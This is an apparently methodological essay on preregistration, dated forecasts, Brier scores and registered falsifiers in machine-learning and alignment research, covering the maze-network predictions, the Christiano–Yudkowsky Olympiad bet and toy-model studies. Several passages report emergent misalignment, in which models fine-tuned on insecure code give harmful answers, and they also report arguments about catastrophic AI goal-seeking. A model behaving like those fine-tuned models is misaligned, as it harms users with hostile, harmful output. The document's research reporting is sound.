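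Another objection is that registration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argued that psychology's real problem is weak theory, and *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) cites this criticism among the limits of its own proposal. A vague theory can fit almost any result, so a registered test of it proves little. The objection is convincing for the power-seeking theorems, where the main dispute is about what "power" and "most" should mean.

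The argument is less convincing as a reason to avoid registered tests altogether. Lange and colleagues point out that large drug trials are a prime example of confirmatory research, although doctors sometimes have no strong theory of why the drug should work. The trials are informative because they follow several stages of earlier studies. Lange and colleagues contrast them with an experiment that had a strong theory behind it, a test of the physical prediction that a tossed coin tends to land with the same side up as when it was tossed. The researchers who ran it registered nearly every detail and recorded 350,757 flips.

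Rubin and Donkin argue that exploratory tests can be as convincing as planned ones. This seems right for large, stable effects. The pentagon in the superposition experiments would be no more real if Elhage and colleagues had predicted it. But for a small effect at one of 20 sparsity levels, readers need to know whether the researcher chose that level before or after seeing the results.

Søgaard and colleagues wrote a dialogue between two invented philosophers: Zeny, who favours registration, and Socart, who doubts it. They assume that reviewers would assess each plan, as in a registered report. Socart's best example is a study which found that a multilingual language model transferred knowledge most easily between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how the researchers could have known beforehand that structure would matter, rather than the languages' ancestry or demography. Zeny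 replies that they could have listed the possibilities in advance, or called the study exploratory and registered nothing.

Socart also defends some HARKing. In Socart's example, Ann and Bob both expect a certain training technique to beat its rivals, but another technique wins on the first three datasets. Ann publishes that finding as though she had predicted it. Bob keeps trying new datasets until his favourite wins. Ann has misreported her expectations, but her result is true of the datasets she tested, whereas Bob's is an artefact of his search. Zeny replies that Ann should be allowed to relabel her work as exploratory, which would remove her reason to pretend she had predicted the result.

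Socart also worries, more speculatively, that researchers might register ideas early to discourage competitors, or defend a prediction more stubbornly once it is public. Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on how often either happens. They end by proposing registration only for confirmatory work where a false positive would be harmful, such as research on medical or legal decision systems. They see less need for it where replication is quick and mistakes do little harm. That rule would exempt most toy-model results, but not one that a developer planned to rely on as evidence of safety.

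### What "confirmatory" means for a method

These replies all depend on researchers being able to tell exploratory from confirmatory work. Lange and colleagues tried to apply the distinction to research on statistical methods, where, as in toy-model work, researchers usually generate their own data. In their account, a confirmatory study tests a precise hypothesis about an existing method, such as "method A is more robust than method B in setting X". The researchers write a detailed protocol first, justify their choice of settings, and take steps to keep their own preferences from influencing the comparison, so using a significance test isn't enough to make a study confirmatory.

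Very little published work meets this standard. None of the 115 biostatistics articles in their survey described any part of the research as exploratory or confirmatory. Only one stated explicit hypotheses, even though authors often reported results were "as expected". In 106 of the articles (92%), the authors evaluated a method they had proposed in the same paper.

Lange and colleagues explain why the last figure matters. Someone inventing a method usually tries it on a few simulated scenarios and adjusts it until it works. If they then evaluate it on the same scenarios, they have already partly ensured its success. Even knowing what a dataset is like can influence the design. A toy-model researcher has the same problem if they adjust the data until an interesting phenomenon appears and then measure its strength in those data.

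Lange and colleagues also concede that many studies fall somewhere between the two categories. In one example, some of them compared methods for predicting cancer survival to find out whether genetic and other molecular data improved on ordinary clinical information. They fixed the datasets, variables and methods in advance, but still had to make some decisions during the study. A follow-up study found that such decisions could considerably change the results. They therefore recommend stating how exploratory each part of a study is, which is more realistic than assigning a whole paper to one category.

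### A short template for machine learning

Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part registration form for predictive modelling, where researchers train a model on some data and test it on data they have set aside. In the first part, completed before training, researchers record the research question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and any simpler methods for comparison. They can then experiment freely until they choose a model. Before opening the test data, they complete the second part, in which they describe the model, report any changes to the first part and state whether they have already looked at the test data.

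The first part exists because researchers can make a problem look easier by redefining it. Hofman and colleagues cite an earlier study of how often people share social media posts. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares could be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do, but a model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success without misusing the test data.

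Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students in machine learning work through the form in 90-minute sessions to see how people would use it. The students had to use a 2016 survey of American high-school seniors to predict depression in teenagers, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. Beforehand, they received a version of the data with shuffled outcomes, which let them examine each variable without learning which predictors worked.

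Several students needed reminders to commit to specific choices. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and others left open how they would fill in missing answers. One student registered a method for this and later decided that another was better, but kept to the original plan. Hofman and colleagues think several students would have tried different versions of the problem without registration and kept the one that performed best.

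When asked afterwards what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three of the six students described steps such as changing the model and testing it again on the same data, which would make the new score unreliable unless they reported doing so. They had just used a form designed to prevent this. Even so, five of the six saw benefits in registration, and four said it could reduce machine learning's equivalent of p-hacking.

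The study shows that researchers find it hard to specify a measurement in advance, and that filling in a form won't by itself teach them why they should. With six students and no comparison group, it cannot show that the form reduces false claims. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the study, co-author Jessica Hullman describes registration as "still an honor system" and warns against treating it as a mark of good science. She also mentions a student who realised while talking that his earlier work on transformer behaviour would have been hard to register because it was exploratory. Much interpretability research would be hard to register for the same reason.

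The form would need few changes for toy models. Before training, a researcher would state the question and how they would measure the answer, such as the weight at which a feature counts as stored. They would then explore, and fill in the form's second part before running the final test.

### When the researcher can rerun the model

Zeny, Bell and Kampman, and Vaccaro answer the worry about lost discoveries in much the same way. They say researchers should explore freely, label the results as exploratory, and then register a test. This works well in medicine because the test involves new patients, and nobody knows how they will respond. A toy-model researcher may have watched the same network train many times before registering a test, and so may already know the result.

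Søgaard and colleagues use an imaginary study to show how researchers could register a hypothesis after seeing the data. Hippocrates has ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could form a hypothesis from one soldier, register it and test it on the other nine. He could also examine all ten, register only a hypothesis that fits, and then test it on the same ten. One speaker in the paper's dialogue suggests registering before collecting any data, and the other replies that this would allow only one registered study per dataset. Toy-model researchers can generate new data at any time, but the data come from a process whose behaviour they already know.

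A registered rerun is more useful when the result varies from seed to seed, because a test on reserved seeds can expose a lucky finding. If the pentagon appears with nearly every seed, the rerun will succeed, and readers will learn nothing they couldn't have learned by running the code.

Registration works better when the researcher cannot easily find out the result beforehand, for example because the model is too expensive to train in secret or, as in Thomas and colleagues' protocol, does not exist yet. It best suits claims that findings from small networks will transfer to language models. A researcher could spend months exploring small networks without registering anything, then register how they expect features to be arranged in the next suitable language model.

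## Registered predictions by alignment researchers

A registered prediction is a dated forecast of a result, often with a probability. A researcher can register one about the next language model without registering a study, and can choose the analysis later. A study plan fixes the analysis in advance but may not include the result the researcher expects.

That freedom means a prediction offers little protection against forking paths. Someone who predicts that weight decay will make a network store more features can still try all 256 versions of the study and report one where it does, though they can no longer claim to have expected the opposite.

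### Hindsight bias and the Brier score

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think we could have predicted a result once we know it. It makes discoveries look obvious and stops researchers from learning which of their intuitions are reliable, because they remember the wrong ones as right. A dated forecast gives them a record to check their memory against.

Probabilities make the check more informative, since "I think so" could mean 55% or 95%. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a forecast p of an event, it is

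B = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose Maya and Tom forecast whether a pattern found in a small network will appear in each of ten larger ones. Maya says 90% every time and Tom says 60%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Maya scores 0.01 and Tom 0.16 when the pattern appears, and Maya scores 0.81 and Tom 0.36 when it doesn't. If it appears in seven of the ten, Maya averages 0.25 and Tom 0.22. Both thought the pattern more likely than not, but Maya was overconfident and did no better than someone who answered 50% throughout.

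Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has probability q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the score worse on average. Luck matters a great deal on a single question, though. Maya would have beaten Tom on seven of these ten questions.

### The maze network

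In early 2023, Alex Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorems, led a small team studying a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network by rewarding it when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The mouse always started at the bottom left, and during training the cheese was always in a 5×5 block of squares at the top right. Training therefore didn't show whether the network had learned to seek cheese, the corner or something else. To find out, the team put the cheese in other places.

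Turner's interest came from shard theory, the view that training gives an agent several goals, or "shards", each of which becomes active in situations like those where pursuing it led to reward. The rival view is that a trained agent pursues a single fixed objective.

Team members recorded their own predictions during the project. Before publishing any results, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked forum readers for theirs. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* described the training and asked readers to post probabilities publicly before looking at anyone else's. The team included some questions it had not answered, so that the list would not give away its findings. Turner also promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive. That promise is weaker than a journal's promise in a registered report, because Turner already knew what the team had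 found in its completed first phase of experiments.

Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues published their findings on 11 March 2023 in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which describes two ways of changing the mouse's behaviour without retraining the network. In the first, they recorded the network's internal activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference as the mouse moved. The mouse then ignored the cheese most of the time and headed for the top right. In the second, they raised one of the 32,768 numbers at one layer, which drew the mouse towards a chosen place. This worked reliably in the upper right of the maze and less well elsewhere.

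| Question | Readers' probabilities | What the team reported in March |
|---|---|---|
| A simple readout halfway through the network recovers the cheese's position with over 70% accuracy | 60% to 80% | No result; the team held this work back for later |
| An edit can halve how often the mouse gets the cheese, while cutting its success at reaching the corner by no more than a quarter | 85% to 92% | A large effect, measured in a different way |
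| Editing at most 0.1% of activations can easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes | 10% to 62% | Editing one activation often worked, but there was no success rate across mazes |
| "We will conclude" that the network combines a part that seeks cheese and a part that seeks the corner | 60% to 85% | Yes, but its goals are richer than those two |
| The network plans towards a single objective | 0.5% to 80% | No |

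Most readers who answered the last question assigned a probability of 10% or less to a single objective, so they already expected the finding that most supported shard theory over its rival. An answer of 80% would score 0.64 on this question, compared with 0.01 for an answer of 10%.

The questionnaire offered two alternatives to a single objective: several goals that depend on context, or "something else weirder". Readers disagreed widely. One gave 60% to several goals and 30% to something weirder, while another gave 20% and 70%. The team favours several goals, but the questionnaire included no test that could distinguish these alternatives, so nobody can score the answers.

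### Sharp questions and later judgements

A forecast needs a clear rule for deciding whether it came true. The question about halving cheese-getting is precise, because it specifies a quantity and two thresholds. But Turner's team instead measured the probability that the mouse turns towards the cheese at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The question about steering the mouse also has thresholds, but its answer depends on what counts as "easily" and "a range of places". When a reader asked for success rates in the largest mazes, a team member guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, without having run the statistics.

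Questions beginning "We will conclude" are much weaker, because readers have to forecast the team's opinion. One was whether the team would conclude that further training was more promising than editing for changing how much the mouse sought cheese. Three readers gave 60%, 70% and 95%. One reader wrote "conclude what you want%", and another asked what "more promising" and "we will conclude" meant.

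The concern is justified, because the team's expectations did affect how it read the evidence. It had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed behaviour that fitted neither goal as an exception. Its members caught this mistake themselves shortly before publishing. Recording a prediction can help a researcher notice such a bias, but it can also strengthen the wish to see the prediction come true.

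An appendix to the questionnaire asked about statistical patterns, including one that Turner had proposed testing before the project began. If an agent simply prefers earlier rewards, the number of steps to the cheese should affect its behavior. Shard theory suggested that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter too, even through a wall. The first analysis found this effect, and the team presented it as a successful prediction.

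Closer analysis weakened the evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Grietzer and Turner reported a correlation of 0.886 between two of their most predictive distances, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese did not reduce predictive accuracy. They now call the evidence for this effect weak, and Turner would no longer make it a headline result. They still have strong evidence that the mouse favours cheese that is fewer steps away, or nearer the corner in a straight line.

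The same analysis shows how much a score can depend on the resolution rule. One reader gave 92% to the claim that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese fewer steps from the top-right square, other distances being equal. On its own, that distance predicted behaviour in the expected direction. Its effect reversed when the other distances were included, and Grietzer and Turner advise against interpreting it. The reader scores 0.006 if the claim counts as true and 0.85 if it counts as false, but a scorer could also drop the question.

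### The missing retrospective

Turner promised to publish the team's own answers in a retrospective, and the team repeated in its March findings that a review of the predictions would follow. The retrospective seems never to have appeared. None of the posts listed as linking to the questionnaire or the findings is a retrospective, and the copy of the questionnaire on Turner's website lacks the sentence that promised one. The team did keep its more important promise, to publish its findings. But without the team's answers, readers can't tell how often shard theory led its supporters to the right forecast.

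Turner has publicly claimed credit for one successful prediction. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one feature inside the model. Turner then pointed out that, after seeing the cheese edit work on only a few mazes, they had given a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models.

The forecast deserves credit because Turner published it before most researchers took an interest in such edits, but the version in the March findings is narrower. There, Turner gives a 60% probability that the method can "quickly ablate or modify" a language model's values without further training, and treats whether it would work well or reliably as a separate question. Turner had lowered the figure to 35% on 4 March and raised it to 65% five days later. If the claim came true, the Brier scores for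 60%, 35% and 65% would be 0.16, 0.42 and 0.12. For the most striking maze result, steering the mouse with one activation, Turner admits running the experiment before recording any prediction.

A forecaster who makes many predictions and later mentions only the successes is reporting selectively, even if every forecast is genuine. Publishing every prediction with its score would fix this. *Two failed pre-registered predictions*, a forum post about very small transformers, comes closer to that standard. Its author trained networks in seven domains and, for two of them, put numerical predictions in a public repository beforehand. The predictions failed in both domains, and the post reports those failures first. The author then gives a remaining claim about a 40% chance of surviving "the next adversarial test someone runs against it", but this forecast will be hard to score because nobody has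 specified the test.

One reader of Turner's questionnaire suggested recording what results to expect if each assumption is true and what to expect if it is false. The reader warned that a forecaster can otherwise explain away a failed prediction and keep the assumption. Registered falsifiers are meant to address this problem.

### Asking experts before publication

Researchers who find a result by accident can't register a prediction of it, but they can ask people who haven't seen it to predict it, as the team that discovered emergent misalignment did. The team had trained its insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When the models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, the team tested them on unrelated subjects and found that they gave harmful answers. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language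 models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, later reported that GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave such answers about 50% of the time.

Before releasing the first paper in February 2025, the team surveyed AI safety researchers who did not know the results. According to team member Owain Evans, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed among other plausible outcomes, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' praise of Hitler and hostility to humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, cites the survey as showing that experts had not expected the effect.

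The design is good because mixing real and imagined results kept respondents from guessing which ones the team had found, and asking early removed hindsight. But Evans's description doesn't include the number of respondents, how the team chose them, or their average ratings. The supplement to the *Nature* paper says only that, to the authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted this behaviour and that researchers have generally found it surprising. Readers also need the ratings for the imagined results, because if respondents found most of the list surprising, their surprise at the real results is weak evidence that those results were especially unexpected. And because the survey asked about surprise rather than probability, nobody can compute a Brier score from it.

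Even so, the survey was useful within days. When a reader on Twitter called the result straightforward, Evans replied that researchers asked in advance had not expected it. The reader conceded the point and said they disagreed with those researchers. Others said they had expected the result. One of them, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb other preferences unpredictably, but admitted he was still surprised. Mowshowitz counts that prediction as correct but gives it little credit, because it covers many outcomes besides praise for Hitler.

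The disagreement continued in peer review. In the published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, as the manuscript was then called, one referee found the jump from insecure code to misanthropy very surprising. Another found it unsurprising, because earlier work had identified a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so training on a narrow dataset could switch off refusal everywhere. Betley and the other authors replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their models gave harmful answers to innocent ones, and that models trained to stop refusing behaved quite differently. Their reply is more convincing. That second referee also wrote months after the result became public, and nobody seems to have drawn the same conclusion from the refusal work beforehand.

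A panel's surprise at a result shows that the result was not obvious to its members. This is good evidence that their shared understanding was missing something, and a reason to study the effect further. It is not evidence that the result is correct, and if anything a surprising claim needs more checking. Nor does it identify which theory failed, unless respondents explained which theory they were using. Such a survey would still be easy to add for toy-model researchers, who often find things they weren't looking for, provided they publish the ratings for every item.

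### Two forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known registered predictions in alignment are about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI progress would unfold. Christiano expected it to be fast but fairly smooth, so that trends would give warning, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would resolve soon, and settled on the Olympiad.

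Christiano set out the terms in a February 2022 forum post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad would be able to win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, defined as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

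In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold, by solving the first five problems within the time limits. Neither solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem. The gold medal forecast therefore came true and the other did not.

Under the rule for choosing the hardest problem, the hardest in 2024 was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed, but failed to solve problem 3. Their attempt would not have counted anyway, because they took far longer than the contest allows on some problems. Fixing a rule in advance prevents arguments afterwards, but the rule may identify the wrong thing.

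If we take the stated limits as their forecasts, Christiano scores 0.85 on the gold medal and Yudkowsky 0.71. Yudkowsky did better, but both would have improved their scores by saying 50%. The ratio of the two probabilities is more useful for comparing their views. Yudkowsky gave the event at least twice the probability that Christiano did. If the forecasts fairly represent the views, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's at least 67%.

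Christiano had agreed in the 2022 post that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit (a factor of two). He also wrote that it might raise his own probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Doubling the odds would take 30% to 46%, so the two statements are roughly consistent. Few forecasters say in advance how far a result would move them, and doing so makes a forecast much harder to explain away.

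The forecasts may not represent the theories well, though. Neither theory implies a particular probability for an Olympiad medal, so each number also reflects guesses about how hard the problems are and how much effort companies would put into solving them. Christiano changed the figures considerably after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. The result doesn't clearly favour abrupt jumps either. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but the 2024 systems had finished one point short of gold, an intermediate stage that a believer in smooth progress would predict.

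It would take many more questions of this kind to tell the theories apart. Suppose one theory always gives 16% and the other 8%, and the first is right. Most of the events still won't happen, and each one that doesn't will slightly favour the wrong theory. On average, it would take almost 90 independent questions to favour the right theory by 20 to 1. Fewer questions would be needed if the theories disagreed more sharply. If one gave 80% and the other 20%, about four would be enough.

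## Registered falsifiers for theories and toy models

Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast the Olympiad result, but neither named a result that would make them abandon their view of AI progress. A registered falsifier is a result that a theory's author names in advance as counting against the theory. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations of neural networks should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could in principle prove them wrong. An author who registers a falsifier goes further by committing to a particular test.

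### What a falsifier commits its author to

Suppose a theorist claims that weight decay makes the superposition network store at least 0.3 more features, on average, at 80% sparsity. They could register this falsifier: "If the 95% confidence interval for the gain lies entirely below 0.3, I will withdraw the claim." Together, the claim and the falsifier specify the measurement, the range of settings and the result that would refute the claim. A complete version would also list the checks the measurement must pass before anyone reads the result.

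A significance threshold, by contrast, only tests whether the gain differs from zero. Suppose the theorist observes a gain of 0.1 features, and the number of stored features varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten seeds per group, the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.54. The result is not significant, but it doesn't refute the claim, since the true gain could still be 0.3. With 200 seeds per group, the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.198, so the result is significant and the falsifier triggers.

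A prediction can fail without refuting the theory, because forecasters often add guesses that the theory doesn't imply. If the theorist also predicted that the gain would peak at 85% sparsity and it peaked at 75%, that error wouldn't refute the original claim. A stopping rule sets when to end data collection or abandon a project. "Give up if nothing works within a week" may save time, but a week without success doesn't show that the theory is false.

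The range of data used in a test matters because some data cannot refute a claim. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training examples include no female doctors and no men who are not doctors. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine Spanish word "el" might detect either doctors or men. More data of the same kind cannot separate these explanations, so a useful falsifier would need examples of men who are not doctors. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a "refusal" feature in a language model, but the feature failed to generalise to web text.

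### What it means when a falsifier does not trigger

A falsifier that doesn't trigger supports the theory only if it probably would have triggered had the theory been false. This is the idea behind the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* connects that account to preregistration, and Lakens argues that the purpose of preregistration is to let others judge how severe a test was.

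Suppose a falsifier never triggers when the theory is true, and triggers with probability s when it is false. If it doesn't trigger, the odds in favour of the theory should rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s). This makes the odds ten times as high when s = 90%, but only 11% higher when s = 10%.

Numerical thresholds don't guarantee a severe test. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds before analysing a small transformer that tracks nested brackets, to check a specification of how the network works. But McCann built the specification from the network's own weights, so a test comparing the specification's weights with the network's could only find a difference of zero.

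Two other tests required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of disabling parts of the network. McCann's original prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann then switched to a method whose predictions mathematically equal the measured effects, apart from a small approximation error, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. McCann describes these passes as checks on the calculation and warns readers not to treat them as evidence about the mechanism.

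The informative tests were the ones that could fail. The fourth test, which compared the network's behaviour with a perfect bracket-tracking algorithm, was one of these, and the network missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann also applied the tests to networks trained from other seeds, where the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. The failure on other seeds led to the paper's main finding, that networks trained separately can carry out the same computation in rotated coordinates.

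### When the instrument may be at fault

A theory rarely implies an experimental result without auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instrument works and that nothing else is interfering. A failed test therefore shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity seemed to require. Choi recounts how John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Johann Galle then found Neptune through a telescope. Astronomers also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's unexpected orbit, but they never found it, and this time Newton's theory was wrong. Adams's proposal was respectable because it led to a new prediction that anyone with a good telescope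 could check.

How much a negative result should count against a theory depends on how much we trusted the instrument. Suppose a theorist is 60% confident in a theory and, independently, 95% confident in the instrument. A negative result is impossible if the theory is right and the instrument works, and has a 50% chance otherwise. After a negative result, the theorist's confidence in the theory should fall to 7%. If the theorist had been only 60% confident in the instrument, it should fall to 38%. This is a good reason to test the instrument first and to register what would count as a malfunction.

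The Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025, shows how hard it is to settle these matters in advance. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how parts of a network affect one another, and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to register the experiment, their conflicting predictions and how they would interpret each outcome. The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures shown for different lengths of time.

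Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this sustained synchrony. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was largely absent, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features of the pictures, such as which way a face was turned. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct.

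Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed to the limited coverage of the electrodes inside patients' brains. Supporters of workspace theory suggested that participants may have paid little attention to the moment a picture vanished. Both explanations are plausible, but the experimenters could have addressed them beforehand by setting a minimum number of electrodes and asking participants to report when each picture disappeared. Registration still helped, because everyone can see which predictions failed and which explanations were added later.

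### Prediction and explaining known data

Registered falsifiers make sense only if it matters whether a theorist knew the data when forming the theory. Choi calls the view that it does matter predictivism. On this view, successful predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations, which are explanations of data used to build the theory.

A fact can be strong evidence for a theory even if it was known first. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit decades before Einstein published general relativity, but scientists rightly took it as strong evidence for the theory because Einstein hadn't used the orbit to construct it. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used to construct a theory provide no evidence for it, because they could not have refuted it. Most philosophers reject a rule that strict and hold that prediction is a sign of some other virtue.

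Patrick Maher illustrated one such virtue with a coin that lands 99 times in no obvious pattern. Adel watches the flips and reports them correctly. Peter correctly predicts all 99 without seeing any. Both then predict heads on the next flip. We should trust Peter far more, because his 99 successes suggest that he has a reliable method. Marc Lange replied that if the coin had strictly alternated between heads and tails, we would trust Adel just as much. Prediction therefore matters most when a theory is complicated enough to have been fitted to the data.

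Choi gives an example of how registration can expose a misleading pattern. A paper reports 20 flips that alternate perfectly, but the registered plan was for 35. The author dropped the other 15, and the full sequence has no such pattern.

Finnur Dellsén argues, on the contrary, that accommodation has an advantage over prediction. A researcher seeking only an explanation can accept whatever the data show, whereas one who has made a prediction is tempted to bend the data to fit it. Choi replies that registration removes much of this temptation by fixing the sample and the analysis, but researchers often depart from their plans, which weakens the reply. Dellsén's worry matters less for toy models because anyone with the code can regenerate the data, though rerunning the code won't show whether the theorist adjusted the theory until it fitted.

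Research on grokking includes a good example of a successful prediction made without public registration. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* that two mechanisms compete inside the network, one that memorises the training examples and one that generalises. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the general solution needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general solution needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

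This account implied that a network that had already grokked should go back to memorising if researchers continued training it on a dataset below the critical size. Nobody had reported this effect before. Varma and colleagues found it and called it "ungrokking". They also predicted and found networks that only partly generalise when the dataset is near the critical size.

Registration would have added little to the evidence that ungrokking exists, because others can check by training the networks themselves. It would have shown whether the prediction came before the first observation, and whether the theory had also produced predictions that failed. Varma and colleagues could also have made the test more severe by registering the predicted critical size for a new task before training on it.

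### Advance predictions from expected utility theory

In a 2021 conversation, the alignment researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a theory needs successful predictions at all. They were discussing expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns a value to each outcome, weights it by its probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky used the theory to argue that an AI able to solve hard new problems would steer towards outcomes of its own, and that this would by default end in catastrophe.

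Richard Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky answered that this "doesn't tend to happen a lot", because people had already reached most of its conclusions through common sense. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody, even though we can easily imagine a world in which animals preferred rolling down hills. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another.

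Ngo was not satisfied, because people tend to overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they already have, and Ngo considered falsifiable predictions almost the only reliable protection. Ngo argued that if expected utility theory is deep enough to support strong claims about future AI, it should also reveal something unexpected about the world we can already observe. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them are still relying on theories they haven't stated.

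In later comments, reprinted with a discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the physical world, and it led to the discovery of Neptune. Probability theory is mathematics, and nobody expects it to lead to discoveries of that kind. Yudkowsky grouped expected utility theory with probability theory. On this view, the right question is how we know that a real system comes close to the mathematical description.

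Ngo answered that the first question was whether the idea was clear enough to apply outside a few artificial cases. A theory can be exact in mathematics but only a suggestive metaphor elsewhere. Ngo compared this to hearing the financier George Soros say that some event follows from his theory of reflexivity. Unless listeners share the speaker's understanding of the theory, they can't tell whether the event follows from it. Impressive predictions would be evidence that the speaker has a definite idea in mind.

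Yudkowsky is right that no experiment can refute a theorem, and that facts we already knew can support a theory well. But the argument about AI also depends on the claim that trained systems behave roughly like expected utility maximisers. This claim is empirical, so Ngo's standard applies to it. Yudkowsky stated a version of it during the conversation, saying that a large network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to weight outcomes and possible futures, and use those weights to divide limited resources between plans.

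Its author would have to list the outcomes in advance to turn this into a falsifier. Ngo described an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour. If we can add honour to the list after seeing the refusal, the theory can fit any choice. A researcher could instead fix the list first, estimate a model's values from half of its choices, and predict the rest. The claim would fail if those values predicted the remaining choices no better than a simple list of habits.

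Yudkowsky had once argued that an AI improving itself could become very powerful very quickly. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky maintained that this argument had not been refuted, but admitted having missed that AI would first advance by a more boring route, such as using far more computing power. Ngo pointed out that the argument's importance had rested on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises aloud. A falsifier for a theory about future AI should cover these premises too, since a theory can be correct about a situation that never arises.

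### "Natural Ungrokking"

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), a more recent toy-model study, used registered falsifiers throughout. Li and Sreedhar trained language models with 11.5 million parameters, some of which learned a simple rule and then lost it. For example, after "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". One model trained on web text got 94% of test items like this right by step 925 of training and almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still contained examples of the rule. Models trained on simple children's stories kept the rule.

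Li and Sreedhar think that a stronger habit displaces the rule. Web text contains "he" more often than "she", and the model follows that general pattern. They registered predictions and thresholds in their own repository, so readers have to trust the dates. They also registered a falsifier for each of seven parts of the project.

| Part of the study | Passed | Failed | Could not be scored | Falsifier |
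|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules survive training | 4 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Critical-frequency theory | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Mechanism of the loss | 3 | 1 | 2 | Triggered |
| Adding evidence to restore a rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Triggered |
| Removing evidence to destroy a rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Timing of the added evidence | 1 | 1 | 2 | Could not trigger |
| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
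| Parts without a falsifier | 5 | 5 | 0 | None |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 triggered |

The 12 failures vary greatly in importance. One prediction, about how far the rule would collapse in a public model, missed its threshold by 0.008. In another failure, a control test that Li and Sreedhar had expected to break kept working, which made their other results easier to interpret.

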